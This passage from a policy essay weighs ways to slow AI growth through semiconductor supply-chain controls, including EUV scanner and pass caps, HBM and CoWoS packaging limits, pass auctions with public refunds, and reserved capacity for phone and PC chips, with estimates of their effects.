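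The points that are easiest to check are therefore also the slowest to take effect. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a forum post, argues that policies on building fabs matter over the next decade but not before 2028. The delivery freeze modelled earlier fits this view, since it first reduces chip output in 2028. A government that wanted to slow AI sooner would have to act on passes, HBM, packaging, finished chips or data centres.

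### Are HBM and packaging better targets?

The case for limiting HBM or packaging is that AI uses most of both. The next table shows how much output other buyers would lose for every unit that AI lost, if a cap cut everyone's supply by the same percentage:

| What the cap cuts | AI's share | Other output lost per unit AI loses |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic wafers, 2025 | 12% | 7.3 |
| EUV passes, 2026 | 25% | 3 |
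| CoWoS packaging, 2025 | over 90% | at most 0.11 |
| HBM by value, late 2025 | 97% | 0.03 |

An EUV cap would do worse than the table suggests, because AI companies would outbid other buyers for the remaining passes. An HBM limit would do better, since it would free wafers that memory makers could use for ordinary DRAM.

The main reply is that these shares describe the AI chips of 2025, and designers would change their chips to avoid a limit. This is a serious problem for packaging. *Artificial Intelligence* scores each step with a standard index of market concentration, on which 10,000 means a monopoly. EUV scores about 10,000, packaging 8,100 and HBM 4,174. The index measures only how concentrated a market is now, not how quickly other firms could enter it, so packaging's high score doesn't show that it would be almost as easy to control as EUV.

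Packaging capacity can grow much faster than the stock of EUV scanners. Epoch AI estimates that CoWoS capacity grew about fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Even without a cap, the world's stock of EUV scanners would grow by only 50 to 60% between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. Intel and Amkor already offer other ways to package AI chips, so a limit on CoWoS alone would push customers towards those. A regulator could cover every method of joining a processor to HBM, but counting the HBM stacks at the three companies that make them would be simpler.

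HBM is harder to replace. One substitute would be server cards with graphics memory, such as Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000. A Rubin accelerator with eight HBM4 stacks can read about 20 terabytes a second from memory and the card about 1.6, so it would take 12 or 13 cards to match its speed. Together, the cards' processors would take between 2.3 and 4.5 EUV passes, compared with about 3.1 for the Rubin's.

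The replacement would therefore use a similar amount of EUV for logic, but it would be worse in other ways. If the cards drew as much power as the gaming version, a dozen would need about 7 kilowatts, more than twice the estimate for a Rubin and its share of the data centre. A large model would also have to be split across all twelve cards, which would be connected by slow links. The cards would contain about 1,200 gigabytes of graphics memory for each Rubin they replaced, which would leave less for gaming cards and consoles. An HBM limit would make AI more expensive and might raise prices for gamers, but it would not stop AI companies from expanding.

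An EUV cap cannot replace an HBM limit either, because it would not restrict Micron's HBM4. *Building the Pause Button*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, says that all three HBM makers use ASML's EUV machines for their HBM, but Micron does not use them for HBM4.

A cap on the number of EUV scanners would still leave AI a lot of room to grow, even if nobody built any in secret. The machines in place by the start of 2027 could print enough chips for 93 to 108 gigawatts of AI systems a year if they printed nothing else, about five times the estimate for 2026. The strongest argument for controlling EUV is that new capacity would be hard to build in secret. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that fabs are hard to hide, unlike data centres, and *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that even technologically advanced countries would probably need over a decade to copy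 the supply chain for AI chips. It therefore makes sense to monitor EUV scanners closely.

### Combining the two kinds of rule

A government could back up a strict limit on products with a loose cap on machines. For example, it could limit AI chips to 20 gigawatts a year and let ASML deliver 85 scanners a year, the number ASML plans to ship in 2027. The cap on scanners would have little effect on phones at first. It would be meant to limit how far AI could grow if companies got around the product limit or a country left the agreement.

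Existing scanners can print about five times as many AI chips as the product limit would allow. A machine cap low enough to prevent that would have to take scanners out of use, leaving fewer chips for phones. A loose cap could also become tight if the regulator underestimated demand for phones and memory. The regulator could not correct the mistake quickly, because chipmakers order scanners up to two years ahead.

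Another option is to auction a fixed number of EUV passes and give the money back to the public. If a government sold 200 million passes a year for $1,000 each, it would raise $200 billion a year, or about $25 for every person in the world. At that price a flagship phone would cost $50 to $60 more to make and a laptop $90 to $100 more. Someone who replaced a phone every three years would receive $75 in that time, enough to cover the increase for the phone but not for a laptop as well.

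Most of the money would come from other chip buyers. If AI companies bought 40 million of the passes, they would pay $40 billion, or $5 of each person's $25 refund. The strongest objection is that a refund does not produce more chips. AI companies could still buy as many passes as they could afford, and if people spent their refunds on phones, the price of a pass would rise. Someone would also have to decide which countries got the money, and those with fabs would probably want to keep it.

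*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses a proposal called Plan A, under which governments might introduce cap-and-trade for finished consumer hardware. They would do so if production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, because someone might then gather enough hardware for a secret AI project. Governments could also have consumer chips redesigned so that the chips could not train AI. The objection is that the technology is immature. Barnett and colleagues rate monitoring or restricting consumer computers as "low", the rating they use for ideas without even a working prototype.

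A government could instead reserve part of the capped EUV capacity for chips that are not for AI. If deliveries stopped at 365 working scanners, it could reserve 225 scanners' worth, as much as those chips have in 2026. AI companies would be limited to the other 140, enough for about 41 gigawatts of AI chips a year. If AI demand grew by 40% a year, it would exceed that limit in 2028, but AI companies could not outbid phone makers for the reserved capacity.

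The strongest objection to the reserve is that it would protect certain kinds of chips without controlling who bought them. Memory makers could use reserved passes to print ordinary DRAM, then sell it to AI data centres. To prevent this, the government would also have to reserve some of the finished memory for phone and PC makers.

Of these designs, a reserve would help phone and PC buyers most. But it would require a full count of EUV passes by product, and a regulator with that count could directly limit passes for AI chips, without limiting how many scanners ASML delivers.
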